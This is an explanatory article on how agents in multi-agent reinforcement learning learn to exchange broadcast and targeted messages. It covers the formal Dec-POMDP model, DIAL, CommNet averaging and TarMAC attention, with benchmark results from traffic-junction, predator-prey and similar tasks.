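# Broadcast and targeted messages between learning agents, and how agents filter out irrelevant or misleading ones

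## How agents learn to communicate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. Each agent observes, acts and receives rewards, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase those rewards. In many tasks no single agent observes enough to act well, so researchers give the agents a channel for messages and let training determine what the messages mean. Two research groups did this with deep neural networks in 2016. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents exchange a few bits at a time, while Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, had them exchange vectors of real numbers.

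In both designs, the agents mostly broadcast, sending every other agent the same message. Later designs added targeted messages, which are meant for only some receivers, and ways for a receiver to use only part of what arrives. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviewed 29 publications and found no method that is best for every problem.

### A team of search robots

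This section uses one small example throughout. Five robots enter a damaged building with an east room and a west room on each of its two floors. One room is on fire and one contains a bomb. The fire is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, regardless of where the bomb is. One robot is a firefighter, one defuses bombs, and three are scouts, A, B and C. Each robot sees only its immediate surroundings. The team earns one point if the first room the firefighter chooses is the one on fire, and another if the first room the defuser chooses contains the bomb. All five robots receive the same total. The scouts can't earn points by moving, so they are useful only for what they tell the others.

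In *TarMAC*, Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019) point out that a report of smoke in the kitchen matters a lot to a firefighter but very little to a bomb-defuser.

### The formal model

The usual mathematical description of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, set it out for two agents. For n agents, and with a message channel added, it consists of

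⟨S, A₁…Aₙ, P, R, Ω₁…Ωₙ, O, M, γ⟩

where

- S is the set of possible states of the world (where the fire, the bomb and the robots are);
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i;
- P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take those actions;
- R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the reward, a single number for the whole team;
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations;
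- M is the set of messages an agent can send;
- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, agent i chooses an action and a message together, (aᵢ, mᵢ), according to a policy πᵢ(aᵢ, mᵢ | hᵢ). The history hᵢ contains what the agent has observed and done and the messages it has received. The team looks for policies that maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ].

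Neither the transition function P nor the reward function R includes messages. A message can't move a robot or put out a fire by itself, so it can raise or lower the reward only by changing what a receiver does. This causes most of the difficulty in learning to communicate and in defending against bad messages.

Papers differ in how they model the timing, addressing and delivery of messages. In the work of Das and colleagues, as in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026), a message arrives one step after its sender chose it. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents exchange messages and then act on them within the same step. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) gives each message two indices, so that mⁱʲ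 goes from agent i to agent j. Both indices are needed when a sender can send different messages to different receivers. The paper also adds a link variable that is 1 when the message gets through and 0 when it does not.

Goldman and Zilberstein describe the general problem of finding the best policies as NEXP-complete, which implies that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Adding a message channel does not change this worst case. Foerster and colleagues illustrate the number of possible policies with a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only by leaving a light on or off. One of them must announce when all have been there. With four prisoners and ten days, a single prisoner has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies. That is too many to search exhaustively, so researchers train neural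 networks and accept a good policy in place of the best one.

Goldman and Zilberstein also show that when agents can communicate directly, exchanging their raw observations is enough for optimal control, so in principle the scouts don't need a special code. But in practice channels are narrow, observations such as camera images are large, and a receiver with many teammates still has to find the useful information in their messages.

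### Training together, acting apart

Most current systems give agents more information during training than they will have in use. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution, and Wittner found it is the most common arrangement in the field. For example, a team of robots can train in a simulator where all information is available, then enter a real building with only their own sensors and the message channel.

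The version that Das and colleagues use is typical. Each agent has a policy network, the actor. During training there is also one shared network, the critic, which takes in the internal states and actions of all the agents and estimates the total reward still to come, Q. Each actor then follows the gradient

E[∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ)]

which makes an action more probable in proportion to the critic's estimate for it. The critic helps because it takes account of what the other agents did. From the firefighter's point of view alone, the same choice of room seems to pay off on some days and fail on others, partly because its teammates are changing their behaviour too. Once training ends, the designers discard the critic, and each agent acts on its own history.

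Agents often share one set of network weights and differ only in their inputs. Sharing weights can determine whether agents learn to communicate at all. In the four-prisoner riddle, agents that learned separate networks by trial and error did no better than agents with no communication channel.

Training determines how a receiver reacts to messages, and normally every message during training comes from a teammate with the same reward. The receiver encounters faulty or dishonest senders in training only if the designers include them.

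### Continuous and discrete messages

A message can be a continuous vector of real numbers or a discrete symbol from a fixed set, such as a single bit. The difference matters mainly for training.

Neural networks learn by backpropagation: a computer measures the error at the output and works backwards through the network, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. If a message is continuous, the sender's output is simply an input to the receiver's network, and the two form one larger network. Write Lⱼ for the receiver's error, mᵢ for the message and θᵢ for the sender's weights. The chain rule of calculus gives

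∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ = (∂Lⱼ/∂mᵢ) · (∂mᵢ/∂θᵢ)

The first factor is the direction in which each number in the message should move to reduce the receiver's error. The second factor converts that direction into changes to the sender's weights, so the sender gets detailed feedback from the receiver.

A one-bit message breaks the chain of derivatives that carries feedback to the sender. The sender computes a number x and transmits 1 if x is above zero and 0 otherwise. A small change in x nearly always leaves the bit unchanged, so the derivative is zero.

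One remedy is to treat sending a message as another action and learn it from the reward, so that agents send a message more often if better results have followed it. Foerster and colleagues call their version reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), and they use a small game to explain why it struggles. Two agents each see a random bit, s₁ and s₂. Agent 1 sends a bit to agent 2, which then picks an action a₂, and the team's reward is (−1) raised to the power s₁ + s₂ + a₂. Agent 2 can always earn a reward of 1 if it learns s₁. But until agent 2 starts responding to the message, the average reward after any message is exactly zero, so agent 1 has no reason to prefer one message to another. Agent 2, in turn, gains nothing by responding until the messages carry information about s₁.

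Their alternative, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), sends real numbers during training and rounds them to bits afterwards. During training, the channel adds random noise to x and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noise distorts values of x near zero the most, so the sender learns to produce large positive or negative values, which survive the later rounding. In the tiny game, the feedback no longer cancels, because it depends on what agent 2 saw and did. In a harder test, two agents had to tell each other a handwritten digit at one bit per step. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

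The straight-through estimator sends a true 0 or 1, then backpropagates as though the rounding had never happened. The Gumbel-softmax replaces a random choice between symbols with a smooth approximation. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compared five discretization methods on the same tasks, and none was best on all of them. DIAL's noisy channel and two hybrids were the most consistent, while the plain straight-through estimator and the plain Gumbel-softmax did well on some tasks and failed completely on others. With the smooth methods, receivers train on values between 0 and 1 but receive only 0s and 1s in use, which they may misread.

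Gates, the learned yes-or-no decisions to send or use a message, are discrete as well and need the same kind of workaround.

### Relevance, reliability and what a message adds

Suppose the firefighter is on the stairs and scout A sends a message meaning "the fire is on the east side". How much should the firefighter rely on the message?

Part of the answer is relevance, meaning how much the message, if true, would help the receiver choose its action. A's message raises the firefighter's probability of picking the right room from 1/4 to 1/2. It doesn't help the defuser, because the position of the fire carries no information about the bomb.

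Reliability, which is separate from relevance, is how far the receiver can trust a message to reflect what its sender observed. Scout A may have soot on its lens, or may be lying. If the fire is in the west and the firefighter believes A's false report, its chance of choosing correctly drops from 1/4 to zero. High relevance makes an unreliable message more dangerous, because the receiver has more reason to act on it. Engineers draw a similar distinction. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts relevance to the task with fidelity, the accuracy with which a channel reproduces its input. Fidelity differs from reliability because a channel can accurately transmit a false report.

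A message's value also depends on what it adds to the others. If scout B sends "upper floor", the two messages together identify the room, and the firefighter's chance rises from 1/2 to 1. If B also sends "east side", and both scouts are certain to be right, the second message adds nothing. When scouts can err, agreement helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each scout names the correct side 80% of the time, two independent reports of "east" make the east side about 94% likely. If B only repeats what it heard from A, the figure stays at 80%, even though the receiver gets the same two messages. A message can even be useless on its own but decisive when combined with another, as in the tiny game above, where s₁ is of no use to an agent that lacks s₂.

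### Two recurring test tasks

Much of the evidence on learned communication comes from two simple simulations. In traffic junction, introduced by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, each agent is a car that follows a fixed route across a grid. At every step, it either moves forward one cell or stays put. It sees the 3×3 block of cells around it and can communicate with all other cars. Two cars collide if they occupy the same cell, which carries a penalty of 10 points. To discourage standing still, each car also receives a penalty at every step, equal to 0.01 points times the number of steps it has already spent on the road. A run fails if it includes any collision.

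| Version | Grid | Roads | Most cars at once | Chance of a new car, per entry and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7×7 | one junction, one-way roads | 5 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 14×14 | one junction, two-way roads | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 18×18 | four junctions, two-way roads | 20 | 0.05 |

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared discrete symbols with continuous vectors on the medium version, using the same simple network for each. Cars failed in 20.6% of runs without a channel, 15.8% with discrete symbols, and 2.2% with continuous vectors. The advantage of continuous vectors was much less clear on the hard version, where the failure rates were 26.9% without a channel, 28.2% with symbols, and 22.5% with vectors, with a spread of about six points between repeated trainings.

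Scores are hard to compare across papers that give the cars different views. Das and colleagues kept the 3×3 view, and their cars succeeded in 74.1% of hard runs without a channel, so communication could add at most about 26 points. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) reduced the view to the car's own cell, and cars without a channel succeeded in only 35% or 47% of hard runs, depending on the reward scheme. CommNet, the model from Sukhbaatar and colleagues in which each agent receives the average of the others' vectors, scored 78.9% in the first paper and 50.2% in the second.

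Predator-prey is closer to the search robots. In the version from Singh and colleagues, several predators look for one prey that does not move. There are 3 predators on a 5×5 grid with at most 20 steps, 5 on a 10×10 grid with at most 40, or 10 on a 20×20 grid with at most 80. A predator can move in four directions or stay, and sees little or nothing beyond its own cell. It loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey, then gains points for every step it remains there. In the mixed setting the gain is 0.05. The cooperative setting multiplies this gain by the number of predators at the prey, which gives the first to arrive a motive to call the others. The competitive setting divides the gain by that number, which gives it a motive to keep quiet. The usual score is the number of steps until all the predators have arrived, and lower is better.

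Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) still used the 10×10 version in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, with 5 agents and a limit of 80 steps. Other papers use the same name for a different game. In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020), three prey flee and are faster than the predators, so no predator can catch one alone.

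### Checking that messages change behaviour

If agents score better with a communication channel than without one, that is good evidence that they communicate, but it does not show which messages matter. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour compared with receiving a blank message.

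Agents can send informative messages even when no other agent uses them. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which a table gives each agent's payoff for every combination of actions, with new random payoffs each round. The agents' messages predicted their own next actions, so they seemed to be announcing their intent. The researchers then trained agents again, but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The link between message and action was about as strong as before (0.198 against 0.202, on a measure of shared information, in the smallest games), because the same inner layers of the network produced both. With separate networks, it fell to 0.028. The agents also had little need to listen, because both could see the payoff tables and the messages added almost nothing to them. Teams whose members hold private information have more reason to listen,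 so the result shows that the measure can mislead, but not how often real teams ignore one another.

The direct way to test whether an agent listens is to hold its observation fixed, replace the message it receives with each alternative, and see whether its action probabilities change. In the smallest games, these probabilities barely changed in 89% of cases, and in the largest, in 99.9%. Switching the channel off after training is a cruder test, since a network may fail on blank input merely because that input is unfamiliar. Listening also doesn't always help an agent, as when a firefighter turns west because of a false report.

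Some papers instead measure listening by predicting what agents do. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's action in predator-prey from the messages it received. Predictions were best with continuous messages and nearly as good with strings of bits. But two predators next to the same prey tend to act alike even without communicating, so the classifier can succeed even if agents ignore the messages.

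## Broadcast channels and what averaging loses

In a broadcast, agent i sends the same message mⁱʲ to every receiver j. If all n agents in a team broadcast, each receives n − 1 messages per round, for a total of n(n − 1) deliveries. That is 20 deliveries for the five search robots and 9,900 for a team of 100.

The number of transmissions a broadcast takes depends on the channel. By radio, one transmission reaches every robot in range. Over separate links, the sender must transmit a copy to each receiver, so Zhang and colleagues count a broadcast to n agents as n messages.

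### Who can hear and who listens

The physical channel determines which agents can hear a message, but not which agents use it. Scout A's radio report of the fire is a broadcast even if the defuser, which also hears it, has learned to ignore everything about fires.

Many methods described as targeted differ from broadcast only in how agents process the messages they receive. In TarMAC, every message goes to every agent, and each receiver computes its own attention weights for the incoming messages. Attention like this saves no bandwidth and keeps nothing secret, because agents still receive the messages they give almost no weight. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026), which compares methods under equal bandwidth limits, lists TarMAC with a graph density of 1.0, meaning that it uses all possible links. CommNet and IC3Net, which adds gates to CommNet, have the same density.

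### CommNet step by step

CommNet, the model from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, combines broadcast with the simplest form of pooling, an average. Each agent i has a hidden state hᵢ, a vector of numbers computed from its observations (50 numbers in traffic junction). The agents use these hidden states as their messages. Before acting, they go through several rounds:

1. An encoder network turns agent i's observation into its first hidden state, hᵢ(0). Its incoming communication, cᵢ(0), starts at zero.
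2. In round k, the agent updates its hidden state from the old one and from what it has heard: hᵢ(k+1) = fₖ(hᵢ(k), cᵢ(k)).
3. All agents broadcast their new hidden states, and each receives the average of the others:

   cᵢ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ − hᵢ) / (n − 1)

4. After the last round, an output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each action, and the agent draws one.

In a recurrent version, each round is also a time step, and the agents act after every round.

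The same trained network works for any number of agents. In the simplest case, the update is hᵢ(k+1) = σ(H hᵢ(k) + C cᵢ(k)), where H and C are learned matrices and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. All agents share H and C, whose sizes depend on the length of a hidden state and not on n. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the pooled vector in the same range whether 4 or 19 others are sending. The order of the agents doesn't matter because it doesn't change the sum. Cars can therefore enter and leave the junction during a run.

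An alternative to averaging is to feed all the hidden states side by side into one large network, but that network only works for a fixed number of agents in a fixed order. In the medium traffic junction, it failed in 12.5% of runs, against 2.2% for CommNet. In a simulated battle of five against five, it won 17.7% of the time, compared with 44.5% for CommNet and 34.2% for agents with no channel.

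An average can carry a lot of information. Sukhbaatar and colleagues drew 5 agents at random from a pool of 500, had each pull one of five levers, and rewarded them for the number of different levers pulled. Each agent knew only its own identity number. Random choices would cover 67% of the levers on average. Agents that could not communicate covered 59%, while CommNet agents covered 94% after reinforcement learning and 99% when trained on a correct solution. For that solution, each agent had to work out its rank among the five from its own number and an average of the others' messages.

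### Two other broadcast designs

After training, DIAL's agents send bits, and a message influences the receiver at the next time step. DIAL also differs from CommNet in how many messages a receiver must combine. Foerster and colleagues tested DIAL with two to four agents, on tasks where a receiver read only one message at a time, either the state of the light in the prisoners' riddle or the other player's message in the digit games. Their results are therefore evidence about how agents learn a code, but not about how they combine several messages.

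In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, every agent posts a discrete message to a public "chat room" and reads all the posts, using attention to decide how much each one counts. When the researchers replaced the learned weights with equal ones in a four-predator hunt, performance fell much more for discrete messages than for continuous ones. They suggest that continuous messages can make up for the missing weights. A sender of real numbers can make important messages larger and unimportant ones smaller, which is hard to do with bits. Averaging also makes bit strings ambiguous, because 01 and 10 have the same average as 00 and 11, (½, ½).

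One advantage of a small public vocabulary is that people can use it. In the same hunt, with 16 possible messages, a person chose one predator's messages using a chart of the messages agents usually sent in each situation. The team did slightly worse than when the trained network chose them, but better than with random messages.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose the scouts send +1 for "the fire is in the east", −1 for "west" and 0 for "I don't know". If A sends +1 and B sends −1, the average is 0, the same as if both had sent 0. The firefighter can't distinguish two scouts who contradict each other from two who know nothing, although a contradiction means at least one of them is wrong. Averaging also loses who sent what, since +1 from A and 0 from B gives the same result as the reverse. It loses how many scouts reported as well, since one report of +1 and ten reports of +1 both average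 to +1.

Averaging also dilutes relevant messages with irrelevant ones. If a receiver averages 20 messages and only one is relevant, that message has a weight of 5% in the pooled vector. If the other 19 vary independently and as widely as the relevant one, the noise they add is typically √19, or about 4.4, times as large as the signal.

Senders can learn to reduce this noise. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined trained cars in the medium junction, most of the communication vectors were close to zero. The rest formed a few clusters, and the three they examined came from cars at particular places and coincided with braking by the other car. They suggest that broadcasting may explain this, because "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand". But a car that sends zeros still counts in the average, so one relevant message among 19 near-zero ones arrives at a twentieth of its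 strength. The receiver would have to amplify it by a factor that changes as cars come and go. In the hard junction, averaging over only the cars within range made little difference, with failures in 21.1% of runs against 22.5% for full broadcast.

A better code can also preserve information when messages are averaged. If each scout sends both x and x², the reports +1 and −1 average to (0, 1), while two reports of 0 average to (0, 0). For two senders, these averages are enough to recover both values, though not who sent which. For n senders, the averages of x, x² and so on up to xⁿ are enough. The information lost in averaging therefore depends on the length and precision of the messages, and larger teams need messages that are both longer and more precise.

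### Averaging against attention in larger teams

Attention gives each message its own weight, so it might do better than an equal average as teams grow. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (Vanneste, Somers and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a one-step game. The game picks two labels from a set and gives each agent one of them at random. Each agent must then say how many others share its label, and scores 1 if it is right. The agents used the CommNet design with one round of communication and messages of 16 numbers, and pooled the messages either by averaging or by attention. The researchers trained each version five times. The table gives the average score per agent near the end of training, with its standard deviation.

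| Agents | Possible labels | No channel | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.379 ± 0.025 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.380 ± 0.024 | 0.998 ± 0.004 | 0.995 ± 0.006 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.379 ± 0.024 | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.941 ± 0.051 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.379 ± 0.025 | 0.993 ± 0.008 | 0.847 ± 0.153 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.149 ± 0.011 | 0.930 ± 0.137 | 0.858 ± 0.178 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.073 ± 0.006 | 0.564 ± 0.092 | 0.492 ± 0.104 |
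| 24 | 3 | 0.065 ± 0.006 | 0.381 ± 0.091 | 0.363 ± 0.046 |

Averaging matched or beat attention in every version of the game. With 8 or more agents, though, the gap was smaller than the spread between runs, so there is only weak evidence that averaging is better in large teams. The game also suits averaging, because every message is equally relevant and the answer is a count. With three labels, agents could signal each label with a 1 in a separate position, and the average would give the exact proportions. Scores for both methods still fell sharply as the team grew, which the researchers attribute partly to the larger number of possible answers. Attention could have copied averaging by learning equal weights, so its lower scores probably reflect its slower training.

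To see why averaging did so well, Vanneste and colleagues examined a smaller case with three agents, eight labels and messages of four numbers. The agents used only two of the four numbers. Across the labels, one rose roughly exponentially and the other roughly logarithmically, so the eight messages lay along a curve. The average of two messages is the midpoint between them, and every pair of labels had a distinct midpoint except for two pairs that were nearly indistinguishable. This code works like the x and x² example, but the agents only had to separate two incoming messages.

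Later work suggests that the task matters more than the number of agents. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) compared pooling by averaging with pooling by attention in battles from the video game StarCraft II, where agents exchange messages with neighbours and can relay information over several hops. Attention consistently did better in a very difficult battle with a team of six. In two battles with teams of ten, averaging did about as well as attention when messages could travel at least five hops, but attention did better with a single hop.

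The content of the messages also matters. Zhang and colleagues added two terms to the training objective, one favouring compact messages and the other messages that differ between agents. CommNet's success rate in the easy traffic junction rose from 71.5% to 99.8%. The averaging step was the same in both cases, so it can't explain most of the original failures. One likely reason is that messages pointing in different directions are easier to tell apart after averaging.

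For much larger teams, researchers have mostly changed who receives each message. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has agents send messages along a sparse, fixed network. Its method outperformed CommNet in most scenarios, including tests with 50 and 100 agents, but did about equally well in a pursuit game. In *SCoUT*, Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026) have each agent choose at most one recipient per step, and report that their method remains effective with hundreds of agents while earlier ones deteriorate. SCoUT's receivers still pool whatever arrives into a single vector, so these results are evidence against sending every message to every agent, but not against pooling.

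Pooling also makes it hard to learn which message helped. To estimate this during training, Vora and colleagues subtract one sender's contribution from the pooled vector and compare the receiver's predicted reward with and without it.

Teams of language models face a different version of the problem, because a model can read its messages one after another without averaging them. *s³* (2026), which trains such teams by reinforcement learning, points out that the text each agent must read grows with the team while its allowance stays fixed. An agent also has to follow rules that depend on team size, such as waiting to hear from all n − 1 teammates. Summaries can limit the growth in text. In *MACRO-LLM* (2026), language models control a line of vehicles, and each replaces the agents it can't observe with one averaged, imaginary agent. With 8 to 32 vehicles, the load per agent stayed between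 34,000 and 37,000 tokens (units of text) per step. When the agents exchanged their full states instead, the load rose from 41,000 to 72,000 tokens.

### When broadcast is the right choice

Broadcast works well when everyone needs the same fact. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a game called Secret. Five agents choose among 20 actions for 20 steps, and the same single action earns a point at every step. One agent knows which it is. Messages take a step to arrive, so the others have to guess on the first step and can expect at most 19.05 points. With CommNet they averaged 18.98, slightly more than with TarMAC. The two also did about equally well in a game where ten predators had to gather at one prey. They succeeded in 79% and 81% of runs, compared with 14% for predators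 that could not communicate.

The same researchers designed a contrasting game, Secret Pairs, in which three agents each know a secret that only one partner needs. An average mixes the three secrets, so it helps a receiver only if the code shows which secret belongs to which pair.

Broadcast, and averaging in particular, also works well when reports overlap. If several scouts measure the same distance with equal accuracy and independent errors, the average of their readings is more accurate than any one of them. Averaging four readings halves the typical error. Attention cannot improve on this average, because equal weights are already the best.

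Broadcast is also useful when a sender can't know in advance who will need its message. In the traffic junction task, the car that needs a warning may have only just entered the grid. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the cars' view of one another, CommNet still avoided any collision in about 90% of runs on the medium junction. A channel that guarantees everyone receives the same copy also prevents a sender from telling different receivers different things.

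## Targeted messages and how attention addresses them

If the firefighter averages the four messages it receives, each has a weight of 0.25, whether it reports smoke or describes a bomb. Attention replaces these equal weights with learned ones. In TarMAC (Das et al.), a sender attaches a short description of the kind of receiver its message is for. Each receiver then gives the most weight to messages whose descriptions match what it needs.

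With implicit addressing, a sender describes the kind of agent a message is for without naming a particular one. For example, a self-driving car might send a message meant for cars going from west to east. With explicit addressing, the car would choose particular receivers, such as car 2, by identity or by a link in a communication graph.

### TarMAC step by step

Each TarMAC agent has a hidden state of 128 numbers, which a recurrent network updates from its observations and incoming messages. A round of communication works as follows:

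1. Agent i computes a message from its hidden state and broadcasts it. The message consists of a signature kᵢ of 16 numbers, which describes the intended receivers, and a value vᵢ of 32 numbers, which carries the content.
2. Each receiver j computes a query qⱼ from its own hidden state. The query also has 16 numbers and describes what the receiver is looking for.
3. The receiver scores each message by the scaled dot product of its query and the signature:

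   sⱼᵢ = (qⱼ · kᵢ) / √16

4. A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

   αⱼᵢ = exp(sⱼᵢ) / Σₗ exp(sⱼₗ)

5. The receiver adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

   cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ vᵢ

The agent uses cⱼ, together with its next observation, to update its hidden state and choose an action.

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, so it is large when the query and signature point the same way. If their entries vary independently with a spread of about 1, the sum of 16 products has a spread of about 4. Dividing the sum by √16 brings the spread back to about 1. Without the division, longer signatures would tend to produce larger scores, and one message would take nearly all the weight. Small changes in the scores would then barely affect the weights, leaving little feedback for training.

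The agents learn what a signature should mean during training. Every step is differentiable, so a receiver's error produces feedback for the sender's signature as well as its value. The feedback to the value is proportional to the attention weight, because cⱼ changes by αⱼᵢ for each unit of change in vᵢ. A sender therefore learns little from a receiver that gives its message little weight.

### What the weights do

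Suppose scout A has seen smoke, and the firefighter gives A's message a score of 2 and the messages from B, C and the defuser a score of 0 each. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, A's message has a weight of 7.39/10.39, or about 0.71, and the other three have about 0.10 each. If A's value is +1 for "east" and the other values are 0, the firefighter's weighted sum is 0.71, compared with 0.25 if all four messages had equal weight. The defuser has a different query, so the same broadcast from A can have almost no effect on it.

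Irrelevant messages still dilute the relevant one as the team grows. With 19 other messages at a score of 0, a score of 2 gives A's message a weight of only 0.28. That is much better than the 0.05 from averaging, but the message would need a score of about 3.85 to get back to 0.71.

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so if all four messages score −5, each gets a weight of 0.25, just as it would if all four scored +5. The receiver therefore can't reject all of them unless it can put the weight somewhere else. TarMAC allows this by including the agent's own message in the softmax. If the firefighter's own message scores 2 and the other four score 0, that message gets a weight of 0.65. Das and colleagues found that this improved performance, particularly when an agent had reached its goal and only needed to stay there.

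The weights represent relevance, not reliability, because the receiver compares a signature with a query and does not check whether the value is true.

Papers disagree on whether to call this targeting. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes TarMAC's agents as able to select which others to communicate with. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* calls TarMAC a traditional broadcast approach with attention. The second description fits better, since the messages still go to everyone. TarMAC transmits more than a plain broadcast of the same values, because the signature adds 16 numbers to each message. It also takes more computation, because a team of n agents calculates n² scores per round, or 400 for 20 cars. Wittner describes the overhead of such pairwise scoring as substantial.

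### A second round

TarMAC agents can communicate more than once before acting. After the first round, agent j combines what it heard with its hidden state:

h′ⱼ = tanh(W [cⱼ ‖ hⱼ])

Here ‖ joins the two vectors end to end, W is a learned matrix, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The agent computes a new signature, value and query from h′ⱼ, and the exchange repeats.

A second round lets agents pass on and respond to what they have just heard. For example, Scout B can relay A's report, or the firefighter can learn that the fire is in the east and then look for messages about which floor it is on. Adding this round doubles the number of transmissions.

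### The original experiments

Das and colleagues compared TarMAC with agents that average their messages and with agents that cannot communicate. In their first task, SHAPES, four agents move around an image of coloured shapes, and each must find a shape of a given colour. Each agent sees a 5×5 patch of the image and its own coordinates. The team's reward at each step is the fraction of agents that have reached their goals. The table gives success rates with standard errors over five training runs.

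| Image size | Goals | No channel | Averaging | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30×30 | all red | 95.3 ± 2.8% | 99.7 ± 0.8% | 99.8 ± 0.9% |
| 50×50 | all red | 83.6 ± 3.3% | 89.5 ± 1.4% | 89.5 ± 1.7% |
| 50×50 | red, red, green, blue | 69.1 ± 4.6% | 82.4 ± 2.1% | 85.8 ± 2.5% |

Attention added almost nothing when all agents had the same goal and 3.4 points when their goals differed, as one would expect if targeting helps. But the standard error of that 3.4-point difference is about 3.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Averaging alone had already added 13.3 points.

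In one recorded run, agent 4 was looking for blue and began to give weight to agent 2's messages when agent 2 passed over blue. Agent 4 later reached the blue shape. The researchers infer that agent 2's signature carried the colour it saw and its value carried the location.

In the easy traffic junction, averaging was already nearly perfect, at 99.7%, and TarMAC reached 99.9%. The hard version left more room for improvement:

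| Hard traffic junction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No channel | 74.1 ± 3.9% |
| CommNet | 78.9 ± 3.4% |
| TarMAC, one round | 84.6 ± 3.2% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 97.1 ± 1.6% |

With one round of communication, TarMAC led CommNet by 5.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.7. Das and colleagues call this significant, but the ranges overlap. The evidence for the second round is much stronger. It added 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6, and accounts for about two thirds of TarMAC's 18-point lead. A third round did not help, and lengthening the message value from one number to 64 helped only slightly.

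In this task, cars received the most attention between the first and second junctions on their routes, where other cars most needed to know about them. The number of cars with an attention weight above 0.1 rose with the number on the road (a correlation of 0.49), which the researchers took as a sign that TarMAC adapts to team size. However, this count can't exceed nine, because the weights add up to 1, and it would be zero if a receiver gave 20 cars equal weights.

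The last task used House3D, a simulator of realistic building interiors. Four agents had 500 steps to find a fireplace using only first-person camera images. They succeeded in 62.1 ± 5.3% of runs without a channel, 64.3 ± 2.3% with averaging, and 68.9 ± 1.1% with TarMAC. The average number of steps fell from 186.5 without a channel to 101.3 with averaging and 82.5 with TarMAC.

All four agents in House3D had the same goal, so the gain probably didn't come from sending different information to different receivers. Attention can also help every receiver in the same way, by giving more weight to an agent that has seen the fireplace than to three that haven't. Better scores with attention therefore don't by themselves show that agents have learned to target their messages.

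### How much comes from targeting

The traffic results don't show what two rounds of averaging would have achieved within TarMAC's own design. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026) compared one and two rounds for five methods on the easy traffic junction. A second round raised the final success rate of four methods, and the gains were particularly large for CommNet and IC3Net, which average their messages. So the benefit of a second round doesn't depend on targeting. With one round, CommNet and TarMAC had nearly equal success rates, at 74% and 76%.

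Later researchers also retrained both methods under matched conditions. Rangwala and Williams (2020), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication through Structured Attentive Reasoning*, gave them the same recurrent network and training procedure, with cars that could not see one another. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* instead held bandwidth equal by capping the product of the share of the team each agent sends to, the number of rounds, and the length of a message. Under this cap, an agent that uses two rounds instead of one must halve the length of its messages.

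| Comparison | Task | CommNet | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangwala and Williams | Traffic, 6 cars (success) | 77.1 ± 5.0% | 76.4 ± 7.2% |
| | Traffic, 10 cars (success) | 83.6 ± 7.7% | 85.9 ± 5.1% |
| | Traffic, 20 cars (success) | 53.7 ± 5.6% | 59.4 ± 10.8% |
| | 6 predators, 2 prey (captures) | 13.1 ± 0.2 | 16.2 ± 0.3 |
| *Decoupling Communication from Policy* | Traffic, easy (success) | 31.2 ± 19.2% | 65.5 ± 29.6% |
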